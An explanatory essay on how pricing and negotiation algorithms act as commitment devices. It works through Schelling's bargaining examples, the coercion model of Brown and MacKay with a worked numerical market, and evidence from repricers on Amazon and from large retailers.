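# What deployed pricing and negotiation algorithms reveal about automated commitment

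## What does it mean for an algorithm to commit?

Pricing algorithms are programs that set a seller's prices without a person approving each change. Online shops, petrol stations and hotels use them, and similar programs bid for advertising space or bargain over contracts. Economists and competition authorities have mostly worried that such programs might keep prices high without the secret agreements that cartel law forbids. But a firm that hands its prices to software also stops deciding them case by case. If it seldom rewrites the software's instructions, its rivals may be able to work out in advance what it will do. The firm may then have made what game theorists call a commitment, meaning that it has bound itself to an action or a rule before the other side moves, so that revising it is impossible, slow or costly.

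A bargainer can gain by giving up an option. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to get it for $16,000. A seller who knows the true figure has no reason to believe the buyer's claim that $16,000 is the limit. Now suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

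A commitment holds only if the penalty for breaking it outweighs the gain (Schelling, 1980). If the buyer would forfeit only $2,000 on the bet, the buyer would still pay up to $18,000, and the seller would know it. The seller must also hear about the bet in time to respond. Schelling gives the example of two bargainers who deal by post, where each letter binds its writer once signed. If the letters cross, both writers have bound themselves to incompatible terms and there is no sale.

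### Dividing 100

A smaller example shows both the gain and the danger of committing. Two parties, A and B, have 100 to divide, and both get nothing if their claims total more than 100. Assume they settle on 50 each if neither commits. If A commits to claiming 70 and B sees this before making its own commitment, B can get only 30 or nothing. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B stays flexible | B binds itself to 70 |
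|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| A binds itself to 70 | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

A gets the extra 20 only if B is free to give way and prefers 30 to nothing. Schelling acknowledged that an enraged seller might refuse out of spite. If B has bound itself too, the claims add up to 140 and both get nothing.

Suppose A has to choose without knowing whether B has already claimed 70, and puts the probability that it has at p. A earns 70(1 − p) on average if it binds itself and 30p + 50(1 − p) if it stays flexible. The first is larger only when p is below 0.4, so committing without this knowledge is worthwhile only if the other party probably hasn't committed. If each side binds itself with probability 0.4, each expects 42, less than the 50 each would get if both stayed flexible, because 16 times in 100 both bind themselves and get nothing. The game theorist Roger Myerson (2009), in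 *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, works through a harsher case, in which the prize is 99 and each side loses 1 if both claim it. When the two have no shared idea of who should yield, each claims it 99 times in 100, and on average neither gains anything.

### Rules, threats and habits

A's claim to 70 is unconditional because A stays at 70 whatever B does. Many commitments are conditional. In Schelling's terms, an ordinary commitment fixes a course of action and a threat fixes a course of reaction. A shop that binds itself to charging $20 all month has made an unconditional commitment, while one that binds itself to matching any price cut has made a conditional one. The retailer in Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* has also made a conditional commitment, since its program always goes $3 below its rival. Conditional commitments are useful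 against someone who has yet to choose, because they change the consequences of each choice that person could make.

A threat that works is hard to observe because nobody has to carry it out. Two shops with price-matching rules may charge the same high price for a year, and someone reading their price lists would see no reaction, because neither shop cut its price.

A steady price may also come from inattention. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studied nine hotels whose managers received price recommendations from an outside company's algorithm. The managers changed the price for a given room and date about once a month, while the recommendations changed four times as often. They rarely made small changes, which suggests that small changes weren't worth the time and thought. To a competitor, such a hotel might seem to be standing firm,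 even if nobody there had decided to. It has a fixed stance, a position that hardly changes in response to what the other side does, whether or not anything binds the agent to it.

The distinction between the two isn't sharp. A competitor who knows that the hotel won't change its price for a month can plan around that month just as if the manager had promised to hold the price. Schelling thought that an observer can seldom tell a calculated use of the tactic from an inadvertent one. Pressure to change the price helps to separate them. In the model that Garcia and colleagues fit to their data, a manager is more likely to act when the recommended change is larger, so the hotel is less likely to hold its price as doing so gets more expensive. But a bet of $5,000 also stops binding once changing course is worth more than $5,000, so the difference is partly one of degree. With a true commitment,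 someone also agreed beforehand to a penalty for changing course, and the other side could see it.

### Why software can bind its owner

Delegation means handing a decision to an agent whose instructions or goals may differ from one's own. Schelling saw two ways this strengthens a bargaining position. The agent may have instructions that are hard to change and visible to the other side, like a negotiator whose board won't meet again for months. Or the agent may have its own interests. An insurance company will go to court over a claim that a private driver would settle, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. Similarly, a program may follow a rule, or it may be designed to maximize something such as sales volume and keep cutting prices after its owner, who cares about profit, would have stopped.

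Pricing software binds a firm mostly through a difference in speed. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) point out that firms update their pricing rules infrequently even when the software changes prices very fast. Repricers are programs that change a seller's price automatically by rules that usually refer to rivals' prices. One provider advertises that sellers can "set it and forget it". Another offered in 2021 to react to a competitor's price change within 90 seconds for $249 a month, according to a letter from MacKay and Brown to the UK's competition authority.

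*Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) models this formally. An algorithm in the model is a function that takes the rival's price and returns the firm's own. The firm can replace its algorithm only at random times, which come much less often than price changes. Until then, it is temporarily committed to the current one. The rival can learn the algorithm without seeing the code by trying each possible price once and observing the response. With 50 possible prices and a response every 90 seconds, this takes 75 minutes. If the firm replaces its algorithm once a month, the rival can use what it learned for almost the whole month. Real algorithms may also depend on stock levels or the time of day, and would take longer to learn.

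Human override weakens an algorithm's commitment. At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, algorithms price products by default, but managers can overrule them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that managers' interventions made up about 7% of daily price observations but about 15% of revenue, so managers stepped in more where more money was at stake. They could lower a price but never raise it, so a competitor could not rely on the software to hold a high price.

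Easy reprogramming similarly weakens a commitment. Schelling warned that any loophole the other side can see makes a threat less believable, and an owner's ability to change the rule quickly is a large loophole. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) accordingly treats pricing algorithms as commitment devices only where changing them is sufficiently costly or slow. Whether an algorithm meets that condition is a factual question, and the answer may differ between a market stall's repricer and a large retailer's in-house system.

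A rule may also fail as a commitment if the rival can't see it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that even slight noise in what the second mover observes can eliminate the advantage of moving first. Roughly, a follower who is already sure what the leader will do treats a surprising signal as an error and ignores it, so the leader has no reason to stick to a position chosen to influence the follower. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, reach a similar result when the follower must pay a small cost to observe the leader's move, since a follower won't pay to check what it thinks it already knows.

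These results are less damning than they sound. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* argues that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding randomised choices. If players can randomise and the noise is small, there is always an equilibrium in which the leader keeps nearly the full advantage. An experiment, *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. A rival may also adapt to a rule without knowing it exists. In one of Brown and MacKay's extensions, the rival sees only its own prices and profits. Whenever it tries a lower price, the faster firm's software cuts too and the expected extra sales don't appear, so the rival learns that cutting is pointless. This works for a conditional rule in a market that runs day after day, but not for a single claim to 70 that B never hears about.

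### Price competition in a small market

Most of the evidence on commitment by software comes from pricing. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment with a market simple enough to work through by hand. Two firms with no costs sell the same product, and each chooses a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty buyers each buy one unit from the cheaper firm if its price is 4 or less. If the prices are equal, the firms split the buyers.

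If both firms charge 4, each sells 30 units and earns 120. Their combined 240 is the most they can earn in this market, so 4 is the joint-monopoly price. But a firm facing a rival at 4 earns more by charging 3, which wins all 60 buyers and brings in 180. Charging 3 is its best response, the action that earns it the most given what the other firm does. Against a rival at 3, the best response is 2. Undercutting stops at 2, because a firm facing a rival at 2 earns 60 whether it matches that price or drops to 1. A price is competitive, or Bertrand-Nash, if two firms charging it are each best-responding to the other in a single simultaneous choice. Most textbook markets have only one such price, but here 0, 1 and 2 all qualify because prices come in whole steps. Prices of 3 and 4 are above the competitive level, or supracompetitive.

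The collusion index measures how far firms have got from competition towards monopoly:

index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (joint-monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 under competition and 1 under full monopoly. If both firms charge 3, each earns 90. If the competitive price is 1, with a profit of 30, the index is (90 − 30) ÷ (120 − 30), or about 0.67. If the competitive price is 2, with a profit of 60, the index is 0.5. The index is therefore only as reliable as the benchmark used, and it doesn't show how the firms arrived at their prices.

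Firms can keep prices high by explicit agreement, which means communicating and settling on a price, and is unlawful almost everywhere. They can also do so by tacit coordination, without agreement or communication, which is called tacit collusion when it harms buyers. In the OECD definition quoted in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), each competitor independently decides its own profit-maximising strategy while recognising that their fortunes are linked. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) adopts a narrower test from the economist Joseph Harrington, under which firms collude only if their strategies reward a rival for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from that price.

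Firms can keep to such a scheme without being bound to it. Suppose the two firms have a 95% chance of meeting again after each round, and both follow this rule: charge 4, but if either firm deviates, charge 1 for one round and then return to 4. Staying at 4 for two rounds is worth 120 + 0.95 × 120 = 234. Undercutting and taking the punishment is worth 180 + 0.95 × 30 = 208.5. After that the two paths are the same, so each firm keeps to the rule out of self-interest. High prices are therefore poor evidence of commitment. They are also poor evidence of collusion, since MacKay and Brown argue that rules fixed in advance can raise prices without it.

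### Three tests

Telling these cases apart takes more than a record of prices. The answers to three questions mostly distinguish them, both for repricers and for programs that negotiate contracts.

1. Did the agent take its position before the other side moved, and hold it?
2. Does the position react to the other side, and how?
3. Did the other side learn of it and adapt?

Answering the first question requires dates and a moment when giving way would have been tempting. The second requires a disturbance, such as a rival's sudden price cut, because different rules look alike until something provokes a response. The third requires evidence that the other side changed its behavior, whether it read the rule or learned it from its own results.

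Normann and colleagues' experiment shows how the answers can differ. Some participants could irrevocably hand their pricing to an algorithm for a whole game of many rounds. Others could take the same algorithm's advice and override it in any round. The algorithm followed the rule just described, opening at 4 and answering a cut with a price of 1. Full delegation met the first test by design, and the algorithm's reply to a cut settles the second. On the third test, opponents did notice. Under full delegation, participants put the chance that their opponent was using the algorithm at 81% when this was true and 38% when it was false. Where overrides were possible, the figures were 59% and 46%, so participants found it much harder to tell whether their opponent was using the algorithm.

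People who noticed the algorithm did not adapt to it. When both sides delegated, the price always stayed at 4. When only one side did, prices were lower, even though the human opponent would have earned more by charging 4 throughout. Participants used the algorithm about 82% of the time when they could overrule it and 53% when they could not. By the fifth and last game, the average market price was 3.1 when no algorithm was available, 2.7 when participants could delegate fully, and 2.2 when they could override the algorithm.

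## How can a pricing rule raise a rival's price without any agreement?

In Normann and colleagues' experiment, prices fell when people could let a committed rule set them. In theory, using such a rule can also raise prices, even if only one firm does so and nobody agrees to anything. Brown and MacKay give the fullest account of how in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*. Their model differs from the experiment in how quickly the algorithm can respond to a price cut, and this matters a lot. The experiment's algorithm could respond only in the following round, after the rival had gained a round of extra sales, while the model's algorithm can respond before the rival moves again.

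To rule out collusion, Brown and MacKay assume that the rival is short-sighted. It charges whatever earns it the most in the current period and ignores later ones. Such a firm can't take part in a cartel, because a cartel member has to give up some profit today to keep prices high tomorrow. If its price rises anyway, something other than collusion must be responsible, and Brown and MacKay call it coercion.

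### The model

Two sellers, a fast firm and a rival, each post a price at the start of a period, which is the time between one price change by the rival and the next. Partway through, the fast firm's software reads the rival's price and can change the firm's price in response, but the rival must wait until the next period. The speed advantage, α, is the share of the period that remains after this reply. If the rival can change its price once an hour and the fast firm every 15 minutes, α is 0.75, because the reply takes effect after 15 minutes and lasts for 45. The value of α ranges from 0, where the fast firm has no advantage, to 1, where it replies instantly.

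The fast firm can't rewrite its software whenever it likes. At the start of each period, it remains committed to its existing rule with probability γ. It values a unit of profit one period from now at β times a unit today. Only the product βγ matters, and Brown and MacKay use it as their measure of commitment. Suppose the rival changes its price daily and the fast firm rewrites its rule about once a month, so that γ is about 29/30. If the fast firm barely discounts profit from one day to the next, the expected profit from later days under that rule counts about 29 times as much as the profit on the day it writes the rule.

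A rule consists of an opening price for each period and a reply to every price the rival might post. To design one, the fast firm chooses a target price for itself and another for the rival, and opens each period at its own target. The software keeps that price if the rival posts its target too. If the rival posts any other price, the software switches to the fast firm's best response for the rest of the period, a switch Brown and MacKay describe as the punishment.

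The rival goes along only if it can't do better by posting some other price. For every such price, this must hold:

rival's profit at the targets ≥ (1 − α) × its profit before the reply + α × its profit after the reply

The fast firm picks the targets that earn it the most among those that satisfy this constraint.

### A worked market

Brown and MacKay illustrate the model with two firms that have no costs. Each firm's sales equal 1 − 0.75 × its own price + 0.5 × the other firm's price. Its profit is its price times its sales, so its best response is to charge (2 + the other firm's price)/3.

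If both firms set prices simultaneously and each best-responds to the other, both charge 1.00 and each earns 0.75. If they merged and charged a common price p, each product would sell 1 − 0.25p units. Profit would be highest at a price of 2.00, where each product would earn 1.00.

If the fast firm can fully commit to a price but has no speed advantage, it fixes a price p, and the rival best-responds with (2 + p)/3. The fast firm's profit is then p × (4/3 − 7p/12), which peaks at a price of 8/7, or about 1.14. The rival charges 1.05. The fast firm, now the leader, earns 0.76, and the rival earns 0.82.

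The leader gains little from committing here, about 0.01, while the follower gains 0.07. By contrast, when A committed to 70 in the division of 100, it took 20 from B. The leader raises its price to encourage the follower to do the same, but the follower raises its own by only a third as much and picks up some of the leader's customers. Both firms want higher prices in the market, but each would rather the other raised its price first.

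When one firm can reply instantly but cannot commit, the two firms swap roles. The rival knows that the fast firm will best-respond to any price, so it acts as the leader and charges 1.14, while the fast firm charges 1.05 and earns 0.82. Speed alone earns a firm more than commitment alone, but neither changes prices much.

With both, the fast firm can aim for much higher prices. Suppose it sets both targets at 2.00. If its software never replied, the rival would cut its price to 1.33 and earn 1.33. With an instant reply, the rival's best alternative is to charge 1.14 and earn the leader's profit of 0.76, so it would rather charge 2.00 and earn 1.00.

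That leaves the rival 0.24 better off than it needs to be, and the fast firm can take the difference. It lowers its own target price and raises the rival's, which draws customers away from the rival, until the rival earns only 0.76. In the worked market, the targets end up at 1.93 for the fast firm and 2.15 for the rival, and the fast firm earns 1.93 × (1 − 0.75 × 1.93 + 0.5 × 2.15), or 1.21. Brown and MacKay use the same method to prove that a fast enough and committed enough firm can earn more than its share of a cartel's profit.

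| | Fast firm's price | Rival's price | Fast firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speed nor commitment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Commitment only (fast firm leads) | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Speed only (fast firm follows) | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Speed and commitment | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| Full collusion | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rival charges more than a monopolist would. The firms' combined profit is 1.97, just short of the 2.00 a cartel would make, so the collusion index for the whole market is about 0.94. Buyers do slightly worse than under a cartel, buying 0.98 units in total, compared with 1.00 under a cartel and 1.50 under competition.

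### Why it takes both

Once the rival has posted 2.15, the fast firm has an incentive to break its rule, because its best response is to charge 1.38 and earn 1.44 instead of 1.21. A firm that could rewrite its rule every period would do so. The rival would anticipate this and go back to 1.14.

The fast firm therefore has to bind itself to a promise not to undercut a rival that obeys. It doesn't have to bind itself to the threat of undercutting a disobedient rival, because it would want to do that anyway. Many discussions of commitment focus on whether a threat is believable, but in this market the promise is harder to make believable.

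A speed advantage raises the rival's price by making the rival's alternatives less profitable. With both targets at 2.00, the rival's best alternative earns 1.33 when α is 0, 1.04 when α is 0.5 and 0.76 when α is 1. The rival accepts a price of 2.00 once α reaches about 0.57. In Brown and MacKay's simulations with full commitment, where the fast firm can choose other targets, its profit passes 1.00 at an α of roughly 0.5. Below about 0.4 the rival earns more than the fast firm, so a committed firm with only a small speed advantage is in roughly the leader's position, and its commitment helps its competitor.

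They prove that the fast firm's profit always rises with α, because a quicker reply makes the rival's alternatives worse. They also prove that a discounted sum of its profits rises with commitment, βγ, but this is weaker evidence because part of the rise comes from counting more of the future. The simulations are better evidence because they measure profit per period. With instant replies, the fast firm's profit per period climbs from 0.82 to 1.21 as βγ goes from 0 to 1.

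Different forms of punishment can raise the rival's price. If the software instantly matches any price, the rival's profit at a price p is p × (1 − 0.25p), so its best choice is 2.00. That is the cartel price, and the rival doesn't have to learn a target to reach it, although the fast firm earns only 1.00. A harsher rule, which cuts the price to cost, raises the rival's price more than the baseline rule does. The effect weakens slowly as competitors are added, and with ten slow rivals instead of one, prices are still 18% above the competitive level.

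### Must the rival understand the rule?

In the baseline version, the rival must know the rule in some detail. If the rival posts 2.15, the fast firm stays at 1.93 and the rival earns 0.76. If the rival posts 2.14, the software drops the fast firm's price to 1.38 and the rival earns 0.18. A rival that changed its price in small steps would settle at 1.14 and never discover that the fast firm responds differently at 2.15. The fast firm can earn its profit of 1.21 only if the rival has read the rule or someone has told the rival about it.

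Brown and MacKay therefore consider a rival that ignores other firms. It compares its last two prices and the profits they brought, and moves its price in whichever direction profit was rising. Economists call this gradient learning, and it resembles the price tests that online shops run. When two such firms set prices simultaneously, they end up at the competitive price.

Against this rival, the fast firm uses a smoother rule and charges a fixed fraction of the rival's price. With instant replies, the best fraction in the worked market is 12/13, or about 92%. Suppose the rival has been charging 1.00 and tries 1.10. If the other firm stayed at 1.00, the rival's profit would fall from 0.75 to 0.74, and it would undo the increase. Under the 92% rule, the fast firm's price rises from 0.92 to 1.02, and the rival's profit rises from 0.71 to 0.75. The rival keeps raising its price until it reaches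 1.73, where its profit peaks at 0.87. By then the fast firm is charging 1.60 and earning 1.07.

So the rival's ignorance costs the fast firm some profit, but the fast firm still earns more than its share under full collusion. In one simulation with an α of 0.7, prices settled after about 20 periods, and random swings in demand didn't change where they settled on average. The proof that the rival always ends up at the target covers only linear demand, as in the worked market. It also assumes that the rival only ever moves its price in whichever direction raises its own profit.

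Experiments with people partly support this. *Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Normann and Sternberg, 2021) studied laboratory markets with three firms, one of which used a version of tit-for-tat, a rule that copies what the others did. Prices were significantly higher than in markets with only human players, and it made no significant difference whether participants knew that an algorithm was present. But the firm with the algorithm earned significantly less than its rivals, much like the leader in the table. The human opponents in Normann and colleagues' experiment passed up the higher profit, which suggests that people may need more than a good incentive to raise their prices in response to a rule.

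Learning software may be easier to lead than people. *Reinforcement learning* programs choose prices by trial and error, repeating choices that have been profitable. *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing* reports that a seller facing such a program often earns more with a simple fixed rule than with a learning program of its own. The fixed rule creates stable conditions in which the rival's program can learn that cooperating is profitable, whereas two learning programs keep changing the conditions for each other. Xu, in *Tacit Collusion by Pricing Algorithm with Rule-Based Rivals*, finds that when one of two firms with fixed rules switches to learning, both firms' prices stay the same or rise. US regulators allege that Amazon manipulated rivals' pricing algorithms into raising prices, a case that Schwartz (2026) discusses in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in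 “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms*.

The simulations give conflicting results about which markets are most exposed. In Brown and MacKay's model, coercion raises prices further above the competitive level when the two products are closer substitutes. In *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, close substitutes instead lead to Edgeworth cycles, in which sellers repeatedly undercut each other until one jumps back to a high price. The two studies use different rules and kinds of learner, so both results could be right. A firm choosing a rule would still need to know which kind of rival it faced.

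### Would the firm keep its rule?

Brown and MacKay assume a value for γ and don't explain where it comes from. The fast firm would earn 1.44 once by breaking the rule. If the rival remembers and from then on expects to be undercut at any price, the fast firm would earn 0.82 in every later period instead of 1.21. On these numbers, keeping the rule is worthwhile for any firm that values next period's profit at more than about 37% of today's, as nearly every firm does if periods last a day.

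A patient firm might therefore keep its promise even if nothing binds it. But this argument works only if the rival has a memory. The rival in Brown and MacKay's model has none, so they need commitment instead.

The rival's patience also matters. Under the most profitable rule, the rival earns 0.76 whether it obeys or charges 1.14, so it loses nothing by disobeying, while the fast firm loses 0.39 in each period the rival disobeys. Schelling's enraged seller, by contrast, had to give something up to refuse. A rival that looked further ahead might hold out for better terms. Brown and MacKay show that their equilibrium survives with a forward-looking rival, because the rival's price today doesn't affect the next rule in that equilibrium, but they acknowledge that other equilibria become possible. The fast firm could give the rival a reason to obey by leaving it some of the gain. Targets of 2.00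 for both firms would give the rival 0.24 more than it could get by disobeying, and would cost the fast firm 0.21.

Managers who can override the software make the promise harder to keep. *Algorithmic Competition, with Humans* (Leisten, 2024) adds such managers to a model of committed algorithms, and Brown and MacKay list it among models in which firms have commitment but no speed advantage. In Brown and MacKay's terms, each chance to override the software is a chance to escape the rule, so it has the same effect as a lower γ. The direction of the override also matters. Zalando's managers could lower the algorithm's price but not raise it, and a firm in this model would break its promise by lowering its price.

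Commitment might also come from outside the firm. An online marketplace can decide how often its sellers may change prices and how often they may switch rules. In Brown and MacKay's worked market, a platform that cared equally about shoppers and sellers would allow neither a speed advantage nor commitment. If it cared only about the sellers' combined profit, it would give one seller full commitment and an α of about 0.8. A platform that competed with its own sellers and put little weight on shoppers would want as much speed advantage and commitment as possible for itself.

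### When both firms have fast rules

The coercion model gives only one firm a speed advantage. The rival could buy faster software, and Brown and MacKay expect that firms may end up in an arms race over speed. Their earlier paper, *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), covers the choice of speed more fully, though without commitments that last for many periods. When one firm is faster, prices lie between the simultaneous and leader-follower levels, as in the first three rows of the table, and both firms gain from the difference in speed. If firms can choose how often to change prices, each prefers to be either faster or slower than the other, so equal speeds don't last.

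They also study a game in which both firms submit rules instead of prices. Brown and MacKay leave out schemes that reward cooperation and punish cheating, and find that simple linear rules can support prices all the way up to the cartel level. The worked market shows how. Suppose each firm's rule is to charge some price P, plus a fraction s of any gap between the other firm's price and P. A firm that raises its price by 0.10 then sees the other go up by 0.10 × s, which softens the loss of customers. Neither firm wants to move away from P if

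P = 1 ÷ (1 − s/2)

When s is 0, neither rule responds to the other and P is 1.00. P rises to 1.33 when s is 0.5 and 1.82 when s is 0.9, and it approaches 2.00 as s approaches 1. Each firm chooses its best price given how the other's software responds, and neither punishes the other.

The same reasoning rules out the competitive price. If both firms charge 1.00 and one firm's rule follows the other's price increases even slightly, the other firm earns more by raising its price. The firms also won't both program their best responses, because a firm would rather fix its price at 1.14 and be the leader if its rival's software always best-responds. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) treats this as a separate kind of harm to consumers, because most legal scholarship on pricing algorithms has looked for collusion and these firms are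 not colluding.

Still, the formula works for any s, so it doesn't predict which price two firms will reach. Some pairs of rules never settle on a price. Brown and MacKay recall two Amazon sellers of the same book, one whose software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's and one whose software set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, until the price reached nearly $24 million.

Other models reach more definite predictions by letting firms revise their rules in turn. In *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (Salcedo, 2015), firms commit to algorithms in the short run, but competitors can discover them over time and then change their own. Within certain ranges of the model's parameters, every equilibrium brings the firms' long-run joint profits close to a monopolist's. According to Lamba and Zhuk, that result holds only in the limit where revisions become extremely rare, so that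 a firm choosing its algorithm hardly cares how its competitor will eventually respond. They measure how much the firm cares with a discount factor, which is lower when revisions are rarer. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a factor of 0.5 would mean one revision every 20 years, and a factor of 0.1 one every 180 years. Five revisions a year, which they consider more realistic, give a factor of about 0.99.

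In Lamba and Zhuk's own model, the two firms can revise often, but never at the same moment. If the firms in the worked market can charge only 1.00 or 2.00, each earns 0.75 when both choose the lower price and 1.00 when both choose the higher one. When their prices differ, the cheaper firm earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing.

Suppose firm A always charges 1.00 and firm B gets a chance to revise. B can't profitably charge 2.00, but it can install software that matches A's price. B loses nothing at first, since matching A means charging 1.00. When A gets its turn to revise, it would earn 0.75 by staying at 1.00 and 1.00 by adopting a matching rule that opens at 2.00, so it switches. From then on both firms charge 2.00, and neither can gain by cutting its price, because the other would match the cut at once. B installs the matching rule because it foresees this.

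The leader in the table also moved first but gained very little from it. An unconditional commitment to a high price invites undercutting. If A always charged 2.00, B's best reply in this two-price market would be to charge 1.00 and take the customers. B's commitment to match is conditional, so A can benefit from the higher price only by charging it too.

Lamba and Zhuk prove that the two-price game always ends at the monopoly price for linear demand and for another demand form standard in applied economics. With more prices, both firms do at least as well as under competition, and at least one eventually earns close to the monopoly profit or more. These results require no communication between the firms, but they depend on each firm responding only to its competitor's current algorithm and ignoring how the competitor came to use it.

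When Lamba and Zhuk drop that restriction, the monopoly price is no longer always the only outcome. In a numerical example, it is the only outcome at a discount factor of 0.4, but at 0.85 permanent competition is also an equilibrium, and so are outcomes in which one firm does worse than under competition. Lamba and Zhuk find these equilibria unrealistic because the firms would have to follow long, irregular sequences of algorithms and expect their competitor to do the same. In one sequence, firms choose the always-low algorithm 13 times in a row before one of them tries the always-high one. That is a fair reason to doubt those equilibria, but the discount factor they consider realistic, 0.99, is well inside the range where theory alone can't rule out competition.

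## Do the repricing programs of online sellers work as commitments?

In Brown and MacKay's example, two Amazon sellers' software priced a biology book about flies at nearly $24 million in 2011. The first seller's program kept its price just below the second's, while the second's program kept its price about 27% above the first's. If the second seller starts at $100, the first moves to $99.83 and the second responds with $126.84. Each further round multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. After 52 rounds, the second seller's price is more than $23 million.

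Either rule would have been harmless against a seller with a fixed price. Together, they made prices keep rising because the product of the two multipliers was above 1. If the second seller had used a multiplier below about 1.0017, both prices would have fallen instead. The programs kept applying their rules long after a person watching the prices would have stopped, but neither seller gained from this because no one would pay millions of dollars for the book. The programs were following their rules blindly, and a maximum price of $200 in either one would have stopped the increase.

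### What the seller sets

A seller typically gives a repricer a floor, a ceiling and a rule. The floor is the lowest price the program may charge, often cost plus a margin, and the ceiling is the highest. The rule sets the price relative to rivals' prices, for instance equal to the cheapest or one cent below it. The program then monitors rivals' prices and, when they change, posts a new price seconds or minutes later. Many programs also offer a reset, which raises the price back to the ceiling at a set hour or when undercutting would take it below the floor.

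Small price differences matter on Amazon because sellers of the same product share one page, where Amazon usually features the cheapest one in the Buy Box, the panel with the purchase button. Suppose two sellers both have a price floor of $10 and start at $20, and every five minutes one of them undercuts the other by a cent. They reach the floor in about three and a half days. If one of them has a floor of $9 instead, that seller settles at $9.99 and keeps the Buy Box. The floor is the only part of a seller's pricing rule that doesn't depend on the rival.

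*Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) catalogues 185 repricers from 130 firms, using the vendors' own descriptions. All of them can change prices without a person's approval, and some cost only a few dozen euros a month. The paper distinguishes fixed-rule programs, which follow rules the user sets in advance, from self-learning ones, which experiment with prices and adjust to the results. One fixed-rule product, Prisync, lets a seller stay €5 above the cheapest competitor as long as the price covers cost plus €5. If two sellers used that rule against each other without a ceiling, their prices would spiral upward as the book's did, in steps of €5.

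Self-learning programs make weaker commitments, if the vendors describe them accurately, because a rival that has worked out how a program responds this week may find that it responds differently next week. The seller may still have committed to a goal. BQool, one of the vendors, offers strategies that range from maximizing turnover to maximizing profit per unit. But Calzolari and Hanspach recorded advertising claims and could not inspect the code, so their survey shows what sellers can buy but not how the products behave.

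### Five large retailers

Large retailers keep their pricing programs private, so outsiders have to infer the rules from the prices. Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy drugs from the websites of Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. They labelled the retailers A to E without revealing which was which. Retailers A and B could change prices at any hour. Retailer C changed them once a day, between 3 and 6 in the morning. Retailers D and E changed them once a week, just after midnight on Sunday.

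A price that can't change until next Sunday is a commitment of sorts, and Brown and MacKay take the regular timing as evidence of constraints in the software or in how the company is run. But the schedule doesn't explain most of the steadiness in D's prices. On an average day D changed the prices of about 2% of its products, or roughly one product in seven over a week. The other six kept their prices even on Sunday, when D was free to change them. In the terms used here, D's prices were mostly a fixed stance, and the weekly schedule bound D only between Sundays.

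Brown and MacKay tested whether the fast retailers were responding to the slow ones by comparing weeks in which D changed a product's price with weeks in which it could have but didn't. In the 72 hours after a change at D, retailer A made about 0.8 more price changes on the same product than it otherwise would have (a 13% increase), and retailer B made 0.3 more (34%). Changes at E produced similar results. The extra price changes came after the slow retailer's move, not before it, so it is unlikely that both were reacting to the same news about costs or demand.

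The fast retailers' prices react to rivals, but the test counts price changes without regard to direction, so it can't distinguish a program that matches a cut from one that punishes it. The full reaction took two to three days, which is slow for software. Even so, in the coercion model, replying two or three days into a seven-day period would give a speed advantage of 0.57 to 0.71, which is enough for a fully committed firm to earn more than its share of a cartel's profit.

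The retailers' price levels fit the simpler theory in which the faster firm undercuts. For identical products, B charged 6.6% more than A, C charged 9.6% more, and D and E charged 28% and 33% more. Brown and MacKay fitted a model to these prices and simulated what the same retailers would charge if they all set prices simultaneously. Compared with that simulation, they estimated that the differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. The price gaps are measured, not simulated, but they could partly reflect other differences between the stores, such as more loyal customers at D and E.

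It's also unclear how long the fast retailers keep their rules. Brown and MacKay observed prices, not code, and they infer a short-run commitment only to the extent that retailers revise their algorithms less often than their prices. The data don't show whether D and E charged more because they had learned what A and B would do.

### Undercutting and resetting on Amazon

Data on smaller sellers give more direct evidence of the repricing rules. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (*Management Science*) compares prices before and after sellers turned on a repricer. The sellers' own prices fell by 16.93% and market prices by 9.67%.

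Sellers' own prices fell before the Buy Box price did. Musolff's day-by-day estimates show that on the day a seller activated the software, its own price was about 7% lower and its share of time in the Buy Box rose by almost 6 percentage points, from an average of 26%, but the Buy Box price hadn't moved. The Buy Box price was down about 6% after a month and 9% after two. The software at first undercut rivals just enough to win the Buy Box, and rivals lowered their prices over the following weeks. It is harder to tell whether sellers profited. Both sales and profits fell in a subset of 4,035 offers with sales records, but Musolff warns that sellers who report their costs are unusually sophisticated and don't represent the rest.

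Vendors address these price wars with resetting rules, which work because an undercutting rule follows prices up as well as down. If a rival's program always prices one cent below the cheapest other offer, and that offer jumps from $10 to $20, the rival's price rises to $19.99. With a third seller at $10.50, it would rise only to $10.49. Musolff found that when a seller adopted a resetting rule in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4%.

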